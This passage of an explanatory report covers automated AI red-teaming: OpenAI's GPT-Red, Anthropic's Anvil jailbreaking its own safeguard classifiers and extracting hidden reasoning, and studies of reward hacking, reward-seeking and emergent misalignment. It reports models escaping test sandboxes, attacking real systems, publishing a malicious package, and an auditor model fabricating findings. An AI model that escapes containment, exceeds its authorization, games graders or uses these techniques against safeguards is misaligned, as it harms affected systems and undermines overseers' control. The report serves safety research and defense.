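OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally. It trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks that GPT-Red wrote, but the two models have separate weights. OpenAI wants its products to resist attacks without making GPT-Red's attack skills available to malicious users. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, one model learned both to attack and to defend, so anyone who received the safer model would also have received the trained attacker.

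Withholding GPT-Red keeps only part of its attacking skill from outsiders. GPT-5.5, a production model, already matched the human testers with a single attack when prompted, and it improved with practice. Outsiders would still have to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards and would lack GPT-Red's extra training. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the project's leaders, said that training a comparable attacker is "not a trivial thing", according to The Next Web.

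Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at CSET, found the self-play approach and its results promising, but expects human expertise to remain very important. GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that need a long conversation or an image, and human testers still find things it misses. OpenAI's researchers have also given GPT-Red an attack that a person discovered and had it search for variations.

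## Late 2026: Anthropic's Anvil runs a general-purpose model as the attacker

Anthropic used Claude, its general-purpose model, as the attacker and gave it some tools and a few starting ideas, whereas OpenAI trained a model specifically to attack. Anthropic also announced in advance how good the result should be.

### A public goal and its completion

Anthropic set the goal on February 19, 2026, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects with target dates. By January 1, 2027, it wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for the flaws they found. The goal concerned safeguard classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of reaching it. The company said it set the goal because state-sponsored attackers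 with large teams might one day try to get past its safeguards. The original wording is in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed and altered goals.

The test was demanding because Anthropic chose the crowd as its standard, and in the competition that Nasr and colleagues studied, the crowd as a whole did far better than any single member. It was also loose, because Anthropic itself would decide whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

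Anthropic marked the goal as completed on October 6. In the roadmap's October 19 update, Anthropic (2026) compared the automated system with the bounties the company had run between April 20 and September 11 against its biological weapons classifiers. The system tried the same eight forbidden questions against three generations of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's products, for a total of 24 pairs of question and classifier. It beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. This took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

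The 24 pairs amount to fewer than 24 independent trials because each question appears three times. The comparison covered only biological weapons, although the original goal also named chemical weapons.

In its roadmap, Anthropic thinks its AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have its new red-teaming method by then. On this plan, a model takes over the search for jailbreaks before models take over research as a whole.

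### How Anvil works

In November 2026, Anthropic published a technical post on Anvil, its automated red-teaming system. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 describes the post in detail in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anthropic's main problem was that it had only hours or days to test a model before release, while outsiders could spend weeks or months attacking it afterward.

A run goes roughly like this:

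1. Researchers choose a target, its safeguard classifiers and a forbidden task.
2. They can also supply starting strategies, which may be as general as spreading a request over several messages.
3. Anvil starts many separate Claude sessions, which work in parallel.
4. Each session sends a request, reads the reply and revises its next request.

PAIR worked much like this in 2023, though its loops were very short and relied on detailed instructions from people. Anvil's sessions are far longer, averaging about 200 requests in one set of tests, and Anthropic leaves most of the planning to Claude.

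Anvil also has better tools than Anthropic's previous best automated attacker, which could go back to an earlier point in a conversation but had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores or exploring complex strategies. Suppose the bookshop adds a filter that rates each message from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be trying to learn an ending, and blocks anything above 0.5. If an attacker's first message scores 0.90 and its second scores 0.55, both get the same refusal, so only an attacker that can find out the scores learns that the second message almost worked.

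With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks against guarded models, and the older system completed 75. This comparison doesn't require weighing a machine's effort against a person's. If both systems ran on equally strong versions of Claude, the gap suggests that tools account for much of Anvil's success.

Claude was also persistent. In more than 84% of Anvil's sessions, it made at least five attempts in a row to find the limit of what a classifier would allow. When a request got through, Claude went on to the next part of the task.

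### How strong was the human baseline?

Anthropic had been paying people to attack its classifiers for more than a year. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early round in which independent testers tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, nearly 185 active participants spent about 3,000 hours on it over two months, for a reward of $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, a single template that works, with small changes, on many forbidden questions. In this round, the template had to work on all ten.

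Later rounds recruited attackers more selectively and gave them harder targets. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited applications from experienced red-teamers and people who had already shown they could find jailbreaks. The first version of the classifiers checked questions and answers separately, and some attackers exploited this by linking the two in ways that neither check could detect. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the replacement, a single classifier that checks each answer together with its question.

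By 2026, human testers were finding few jailbreaks. In one bounty on the biological classifiers, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anvil therefore probably had a low human baseline to beat on several questions.

The effort was also modest for a group that could in principle number in the hundreds. Over seven weeks, 430 hours is about 61 hours a week, or the work of one and a half full-time employees. It is one-seventh of the time that people spent on the early round. Anthropic ran other bounties between April and September, so the total was larger. Anvil beat what the participants submitted, but the result doesn't show what they could have found if they had all worked full time.

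Elapsed time is a poor basis for comparison as well. Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are wall-clock time, during which many sessions ran at once, while the 430 hours are the total of individual people's time. Comparing by number of requests is somewhat fairer, and with the same number, Anvil's jailbreaks were more severe on average than the testers'.

Access may have helped Anvil. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that giving government testers deeper access to the company's systems, including safeguards not yet released, led to more sophisticated discoveries. If the bounty participants saw only whether a request had been blocked, Anvil's tools for probing classifier scores gave it an advantage unrelated to skill. This matters for any claim that Claude is a better red-teamer than people are, but it hardly matters to a developer, which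 can always give its own attacker more access.

The comparison also depends on severity ratings. When Anthropic proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks, it acknowledged that the field had not agreed on one. Small changes to the scale probably wouldn't reverse the 23 wins out of 24, but they could change how large the wins look.

In a separate comparison of universal jailbreaks, Anthropic tested the best two of the few candidates submitted in the latest bounty against three from Anvil. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case, though five templates are a small sample. Still, a universal jailbreak is especially valuable to a defender because it can reveal a weakness in the classifier itself, not just in how it handles one question.

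### The strategies that only people found

Anthropic's researchers also asked how varied the attacks were. They sampled attack records from the human testers and from Anvil, and had Claude describe the methods and sort them into 54 strategies.

| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
| Only Anvil | 6 |

People therefore used 48 of the 54 strategies, including all but six of the 36 that Anvil used. Anvil missed 18 of the strategies that people used, or more than a third.

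Anvil was better than people at making a strategy work, averaging a higher score on 21 of the 30 strategies both used. The median score was 0.65 for strategies only Anvil used and 0.38 for those only people used, though a median of six strategies could easily shift with a different sample.

These counts are rough because Claude did the sorting, and it could have split one human idea into two strategies or merged two different ones. A strategy missing from a sample may also appear elsewhere in the records. But if Anvil's strategies were actually more varied, these errors would have to be large and mostly in one direction to hide it.

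A plausible reason for people's lead is that a bounty brings together people with different backgrounds and habits, whereas Anvil's sessions all run on the same model. If Claude tries an unusual strategy in one of every 1,000 sessions, a run of 100 sessions has about a 10% chance of including it, and a run of 500 has about a 39% chance. A person who favors that strategy will try it on the first day.

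The count also doesn't show how many strategies Anvil generated itself, because researchers could give it starting strategies and some of the 30 shared ones may have come from people. Of the six tasks in red-teaming, Claude now does nearly all of the writing and revising in an Anvil run. People and Claude still share the work of inventing new methods, and on this evidence people contribute more of the variety.

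The 18 human strategies are useful to a defender even though they scored lower. A low score may only mean that the person who found the strategy had no time to refine it, which Anvil does well. A real attacker could take an idea from a person and have a model refine it. A developer that ended its bounty because Anvil had won 23 of 24 pairs would lose a source of ideas that its automated attacker has not replaced.

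### Cybersecurity: which successes count?

In the biological tests, the target only had to give dangerous information. In the cybersecurity tests, it had to carry out a whole attack in a simulated environment, over many steps, without setting off its classifiers.

Anthropic used four sets of tasks, two public and two internal. In ExploitBench V8, the hardest, the target has to exploit old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run arbitrary code. In ExploitGym, it has to exploit old flaws in open-source software to read a protected piece of text. Anvil got Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks with its safeguards on. The ExploitBench tasks took an average of about 2,800 messages each.

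Without the safeguards, most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages. With them, most took between 1,000 and 10,000, and the cost rose by a factor of up to 28. That increase would deter a person typing by hand much more than a person using a program, but thousands of suspicious messages also give the developer time to notice. Another goal on Anthropic's roadmap, also due on January 1, 2027, is a system that investigates suspected misuse across many users and conversations with little or no human help.

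People had struggled with similar targets. In one exercise, two outside expert teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. At 2,800 messages a task, Anvil would send about that many for 15 ExploitBench successes. Part of its advantage in this area is therefore that it can send more messages than people can.

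Anthropic also had experts and Anvil attempt the same six tasks on each of four guarded versions of its models, making 24 combinations. The experts tried 22 of these and reported success in 11. Anthropic's records showed that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's definition of success requires the guarded target to do every step itself, so only two successes remained. Anvil met this definition in all 24 combinations, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

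The experts' success rate is 50% by their own count and 9% under Anthropic's stricter definition. The stricter definition makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, since code from a helper model reveals little about them. But a real attacker can use several models, and could do just as much harm by getting the difficult parts from the guarded model and the rest elsewhere. The experts might also have spent their time differently if they had planned around the stricter definition from the beginning. Anvil's 24 out of 24 is higher than the experts' success rate under either definition.

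### Hidden reasoning: 435 requests against 102,200

The third set of tests covered a different kind of secret, the private reasoning Claude works through before it answers. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop users from extracting the full text of this reasoning. In the tests, the target received problems in mathematics, science and programming. Anthropic rated how complete any leak was and counted those above a set threshold as serious.

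Human experts needed more than 27 hours and about 102,200 requests to get their first serious leak. Anvil needed 435, and 智东西 put the 235-to-1 ratio in its headline.

The number is striking but a weak measure of skill. The experts sent 102,200 requests in 27 hours, or about one every second, so they were almost certainly running scripts. Over the whole exercise they sent about 2.04 million. The number therefore compares people using simple automation with a model that reads every reply before writing the next request. A script can waste thousands of requests with little effort from the person who wrote it. The time until a first success also depends heavily on luck, since it records a single event on each side.

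By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first serious leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target tasks. This figure is more informative than the first because one lucky session couldn't have produced it.

Anvil's worst leaks were about as serious as the experts' worst, but Anvil reached that level on many more problems, using 132,000 requests in total. Anthropic therefore describes Anvil's advantage here as efficiency and coverage.

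### Stronger models attack better, with their safeguards off

Two of Anthropic's findings bear on the order of delegation. The first is that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger version of Claude. Panfilov and colleagues had found the same pattern across many open models, and it also holds for Anvil, which is in production use. Because Anvil relies on Claude's general abilities, each new model can improve the attacker without extra attack training.

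This is a problem for a developer that wants to give adversarial work only to models it trusts. The strongest attacker will usually be the newest model, which the developer has had the least time to study for signs of scheming. The developer could run Anvil on an older model with a longer record but would find fewer jailbreaks, and outsiders with access to a stronger model might then find the ones it missed.

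The second finding is that the attacker's own safeguards, when Anthropic left them on, blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions. Of the blocked sessions, 85% ended at the first request, before the attack had begun.

A customer who copied Anvil's design and ran it on an ordinary Claude account would mostly get refusals, which limits misuse. But at a 97% refusal rate, about one session in 33 still gets through, and an outsider can use an open model with its refusals removed, as Franco did with Qwen3. Such a model would probably be a weaker attacker than the latest Claude.

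The same finding means that Anthropic has to switch off the safeguards to use Anvil effectively. GPT-Red has its own weights, but Anvil's attacker is Claude itself, which differs from the customer version largely in its permissions. Anthropic avoids creating a model specially trained to attack, which someone could steal or misuse, but it runs a very capable general-purpose model on adversarial work without the protections it considers necessary for everyone else.

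Incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 showed that this arrangement needs careful containment. They happened in cybersecurity evaluations by outside organizations, not in Anvil runs, but the models in both lacked cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in an initial search of about 141,000 records and the fourth, from January 2026, in records that search had missed. A wider search of some 481 million records found no others as serious.

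In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither fault amounts to scheming, but both are a concern in an automated attacker, which has to pursue a narrow task past repeated obstacles.

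### From attacks to better defenses

The clearest example of Anvil's results leading to better safeguards is Anthropic's work on the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning. The company put together 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Running Anvil from these starting points cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours, and the shorter evaluation still ranked different versions of the defense in the same order. Researchers could therefore test a change and learn the same day whether it had helped.

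Anthropic measured progress by replaying a fixed set of attacks, letting Anvil adapt its attacks to each version, and checking how often people succeeded in extracting reasoning in real use.

| Measure | Target | Earlier defense | Later defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifiers missed | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions got a serious leak | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
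| The same | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The improvement looks by far the largest when measured with fixed attacks. The share of these that got through fell by a factor of nearly 80, while an adaptive attacker needed only three to three and a half times as many requests as before. *SEAS* had shown the same kind of gap in 2024.

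The 0% figure for Fable 5.1 in real traffic also makes the model look more secure than it is. Anvil could get serious leaks from it in half its sessions after 3,764 requests. The people who tried to extract the model's reasoning in real traffic presumably did so with less skill or persistence than Anvil, and they could improve.

Anthropic reports that as its classifiers did better against Anvil, attackers in real traffic succeeded less often. It doesn't credit Anvil alone for the drop, because it made several other improvements to its defenses in the same period. To isolate Anvil's contribution, Anthropic would have had to develop a second set of classifiers without it and compare the two in use. The mix of attackers may also have changed, for example if the more capable ones gave up after the first updates. The correlation still suggests that a score against Anvil before release is a reasonable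 guide to which version will hold up better afterward.

In this example, people still directed the defensive work and used Anvil for measurement. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) tried having a model direct that work too. Inspired by Anvil, they asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to restore the safety of a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote sample conversations, trained a series of candidate models on them and tested each candidate on 338 questions. It could not see the candidates' results on another 337 questions until it had made its final choice.

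On those unseen questions, the damaged model gave harmful help in 71% of the judge's ratings. The repaired model did so in 0.2%, compared with 3.9% for Google's official version. The repaired model also refused 7% of harmless requests, which exceeded the limit Skye and Eam had set of a five-point increase. The official version refused 2%. The questions were fixed, so the test doesn't show how the repaired model would do against an attacker like Anvil. Skye and Eam also left out all biological and medical questions, because they could have triggered safeguards and interrupted the work.

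## What attack work teaches a model, and whether it spreads to other behaviour

The case for handing over adversarial work late is strongest if doing the work makes a model more dangerous. Whether it does depends partly on where the model's attack skill comes from. The model may already have the skill, it may need instructions and tools, or its developer may train the skill into its weights.

| Source of the skill | Examples | What the work changes in the model |
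|---|---|---|
| General ability | Gopher continuing a list of questions; GPT-5.5 writing a single injection | Nothing |
| Prompts and tools | PAIR, TAP, GOAT, Claudini, AutoRISE, Anvil | Nothing, unless the developer later trains on the records |
| Attack training | Gopher after reinforcement learning, the curiosity-driven attacker, MART, SEAS, GPT-Red | Its weights |

The categories overlap a little. GOAT's attacker, for example, had no attack training, but its developers had trained it to answer every request.

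Keeping a general-purpose model away from red-teaming doesn't remove the skill it already has, and Panfilov and colleagues found that red-teaming skill grows with general ability. Keeping the model away can still prevent it from learning about particular safeguards and from working with its own protections switched off, as Claude does in Anvil. For a trained attacker like GPT-Red, the training may also have changed other behaviour.

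### What attacking and scheming have in common

A successful attacker predicts which rules its target follows, plans over several turns, conceals its purpose, keeps going after refusals and works out what the judge rewards. A scheming system could use all of these skills. But scheming also requires aims that outlast the task, knowledge of how the system's own overseers watch it, and the restraint to behave well until a good opportunity comes.

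The overlap is greatest in predicting rules. In an Anvil run, Claude studies classifiers that guard Claude, so it is learning about its own oversight. The model loses this knowledge when the session ends, but it remains in the records, and a later model could learn it by reading them or training on them. GPT-Red keeps what it learned in its weights. Some of that may be of little use elsewhere, since attacks an early version found for one model often failed on others.

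Planning overlaps too, but it isn't specific to attacking. An agent that works for a day on a large program also has to plan, so a developer can't prevent a model from learning to plan by keeping it out of red-teaming.

Concealment in red-teaming differs from concealment in scheming mainly in who is deceived. GOAT's attacker wrote down its plan before each message, where its developers could read it, and hid the plan only from the target. A scheming system would hide its plans from the developers. Skill at writing innocent-looking messages to a target probably carries over to deceiving the monitor that checks a model's work, since the monitor is often a language model too. That skill is separate from a willingness to deceive the developers, which red-teaming instructions don't include.

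Persistence is less useful to a scheming system than to an attacker, because an attacker can usually fail for free. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Now suppose that the overseers notice half of all failures and shut the system down the first time they notice one. If p is the chance of success and c the chance that a failure is noticed, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

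p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

which is only 9.5% here, however many attempts the system plans to make. Anvil's habit of probing a classifier again and again would quickly give away a system that was trying to stay hidden. GPT-Red's training is closer to what scheming requires, because it rewards a single final attack. But GPT-Red first gets to practice on the defender, and a scheming system would rarely be able to practice on its own monitor.

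An attacker that learns what the judge rewards is more worrying, because it may fool the judge instead of the target, and the judge stands in for the developer. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar problem in a model trained to question other models and report hidden bad behavior. Under the first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established, in effect misleading the people it worked for.

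Attack training doesn't obviously teach the other things a model needs in order to scheme. The developer assigns each goal and changes it from one task to the next, and the attacker gets no reward for holding back today in order to succeed next month. Attack training alone therefore seems unlikely to make a model start scheming. It would more plausibly help a model that was already scheming to do it better.

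### How far trained attack skill carries over

An attacker that learned only to beat one target on one list of requests would be little cause for worry. Two papers from 2026 report tests of how far the skill extends.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tested an attacker model on goals absent from its training. They built the attacker from Qwen3-8B, a small open model with ordinary safety training, and took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a scoring guide, which produced 36,220 training prompts. The attacker wrote an attack for each prompt, a target answered, and a judge model applied the guide. A successful attack earned 1, a failed one 0, and badly formatted output −0.2.

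On new prompts for the training goals, the success rate rose 51 percentage points, from 33.9% to 85%. On the held-out goals, it rose only 8.5 points, from 20.9% to 29.4%. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals.

The two gains aren't directly comparable. A judge model scored the training goals with the same kind of guide that the attacker had trained on, while garak's pattern-matching programs scored the held-out goals. On some held-out goals, every attacker scored zero because the larger model had changed the goal so much that the attacks no longer matched garak's patterns. Transfer may therefore be better than measured. But success on some held-out goals peaked early in training, which suggests that the attacker was starting to specialize. Its attacks also tended to use the disguises suggested in the prompts, so it was partly learning to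 carry out ideas it had been given.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (*Learning to Attack and Defend*, 2026) trained attackers at Microsoft with GPT-4.1 as both the target and the judge. The attackers first learned to write single messages, and some then moved on to conversations of up to five turns, seeing each reply and earning a separate reward for each turn. Every attacker was given written instructions. The table shows the share of requests in HarmBench, a standard collection not used in training, on which they succeeded against GPT-4.1.

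| Attacker | Single message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to attack | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (reasoning), untrained | 0.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B (reasoning), trained to attack | 71.0% | Not tested |

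Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary for a good attacker but not enough. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to drop its refusals succeeded only 11.5% of the time in conversation, which is good evidence that removing them isn't enough. But removing refusals wasn't necessary for Qwen2.5-14B, which did slightly better with them left in. Refusals mattered much more for Qwen3.5-9B, which often recognized that the task was adversarial and held back. Its jump from 0.5% to 71% therefore partly reflects greater willingness, not just new skill.

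The skill carried over well to other targets. In conversations with three models from other companies that it had never trained against, the 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of the HarmBench requests. Transfer to new goals was much weaker in the NVIDIA experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, perhaps because harmful requests resemble each other more than garak's goals do. GPT-Red also succeeded on scenarios that differed from those in its training.

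But an attacker can transfer well without broad skill, because a few tricks that work on many models would produce the same success rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training narrowed their attackers to a small set of framings, and two methods for keeping the output more random didn't fix this.

How much an attacker improves with training also depends on the target. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn, and penalised the attacker for repeating itself. The attacker's success rate rose from 21.8% to 67.8% against Qwen3-8B, but only from 13% to 32% against a version of the same model that DeepSeek had trained further.

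Training against a stronger attacker also made a defender less likely to give harmful answers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter defender alongside an attacker of the same size, its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 8.1%. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, it fell to 4.7%. But the defender also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It had answered 99.2% of these before the training, and answered 95.6% after training with the smaller attacker and 88.8% with the larger one. The defenders kept their general knowledge and reasoning. For the attackers, Bullwinkel and colleagues report only how well they attacked.

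### Whether attack training changes a model's character

No published experiment appears to have compared a red-teaming attacker's honesty, or its readiness to sabotage other work, before and after attack training. The nearest evidence comes from training on other kinds of bad behavior.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected open questions about 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this spread of bad behavior beyond the training task "emergent misalignment".

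Two of the comparisons in that study are relevant to red-teaming. In one, the code had the same security holes, but the user had requested them for a computer security class. A model trained on this code did not become broadly misaligned, so the purpose of the code mattered more than its content. In the other, a model trained to accept harmful requests became more compliant but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. Removing a model's refusals, as developers of attacker models often do, is therefore not the same as making it emergently misaligned.

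In November 2025, Anthropic found a similar spread in a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole without doing the task. They taught a model about some loopholes, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those loopholes worked. As the model learned to use them, it began to behave worse on unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but some of the bad behavior remained when it worked as an agent.

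When the training instructions told the model that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable, it still exploited them almost all the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. A plausible explanation is that exploiting loopholes for a reward teaches a model to be a rule-breaker only if it does so without permission.

These results are fairly reassuring for red-teaming, which is authorised by definition. An attacker told that the target's owner has asked for the attack is in much the same position as the model that wrote insecure code for a class. But that permission doesn't extend to fooling the judge. An attacker that earns some of its reward by fooling the judge is reward hacking, and misalignment could then spread to its other behaviour. A reduction of 75–90% also leaves some misalignment. And a model that has learned to attack whenever it has permission might do so for anyone who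 convincingly claims to give it.

Some attack training also directly targets a model's reluctance to attack. For their reasoning attacker, Bullwinkel and colleagues had a judge read the model's private reasoning and score how committed it was to attacking. Reasoning in which the model held back scored zero. The score began near zero, and the model overcame its reluctance after about ten training steps. This was a sensible way to get a working attacker, but it penalized the model for thinking that it shouldn't do something. Nobody tested whether that reluctance also faded in other situations.

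A direct test wouldn't be hard to set up. Researchers could train one copy of a model to attack and another on ordinary tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each, then compare the two on honesty and sabotage. A third copy, trained to attack without being told it had permission, would show how much permission matters.

### What reinforcement learning strengthens along the way

Without such a test, the best guide is research on how reinforcement learning changes traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

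Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

z is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how strongly training favors that output. Bars denote averages, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when training tends to favor outputs with the trait. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked the changes in real language models during training.

Suppose that 10% of an attacker's attempts succeed, and that flattery appears in 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Flattery then appears in 24% of all attempts. If a round of training doubles the weight of each successful attempt, that share rises to 27.3%, even though the judge does not score flattery. The share of a trait equally common in successes and failures does not change.

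By this logic, dishonesty toward the developer should spread in an attacker only if it tends to coincide with reward, as it does when the judge is easy to fool. Padmakumar and colleagues saw something like this when they trained an attacker on a single goal and let one of garak's programs decide the reward. That attacker exploited the program more often than their main attackers exploited the judge model. Useful traits can spread in the same way. After Rosu and Wang switched to a more robust reward, based on comparing pairs of investigations, their auditor's investigations also became more realistic, although the reward didn't target realism separately.

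A model might also learn, more generally, to consider what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

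To measure the tendency, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader liked a certain coding style and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. If the first uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor.

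They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less. In another test, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while that belief made little difference for an early version.

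This was ordinary training with no red-teaming, so a model can learn to read a grader even if its developer keeps it away from adversarial work. But vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect. Two models, one with the effect and one without, are too few to show how common it is.

Variety in training may partly explain the difference between models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, when the amount of computing power is fixed. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model.

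Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task, plus a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, which starts with 1/100,000 the weight of each of the others. Each round of training doubles the weight of every habit that earned a reward. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, that task's habit and the general one have both doubled 20 times, so the ratio between them is unchanged. If the 20 rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each special habit doubles only twice, but the general one still doubles 20 times and ends up with about 2.6 times the weight of each of the others. The example assumes that the general habit works as well as the special ones, which may not be true early in training.

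OpenAI gave GPT-Red many tasks, goals and defenders so that it wouldn't settle on a few tricks, but the same variety could favor a general habit of pleasing the judge. Padmakumar and colleagues saw little reward hacking when they trained on varied goals, but that doesn't rule out reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can exploit loopholes or think about its grader without doing the other. Developers also train their production models on a wide variety of tasks, so this concern is more about reinforcement learning in general than about attackers.

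Reward-seeking also falls short of scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, which gives it no obvious reason to wait for a better chance later. The grader gap doesn't distinguish this kind of model from one that pleases its grader now to protect a longer-term aim, because the definition used by Højmark and colleagues covers both.

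### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told to break into computers, and they attacked companies' systems rather than language models. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about what red-teaming teaches a model. They are mainly evidence about containment, which means keeping a model that is doing attack work inside the test.

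Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That looks a lot like the interest in graders that Højmark and colleagues measured, this time with serious consequences.

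*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models used an internet connection that was there by mistake. Each model was looking for a piece of secret text on a fictional company's computer, and the instructions set no limits on where to look. The models still had their normal safety training, but it wasn't enough to stop them.

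In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty setup, but its later assessment was harsher. Anthropic reran the model from points partway through the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

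In the July account, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real, which Anthropic treated as a reason for cautious optimism. The later assessment found that the same model kept attacking in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. That is still a high rate for a model that might do adversarial work unsupervised.

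Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. But when questioned afterward, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm if it was told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic also looked for a cause in the models' training and found the same biased reasoning in some training records. The rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding this reasoning.

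Clear limits seem to help. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An attacking model's instructions should therefore state which systems it may touch as well as its goal.

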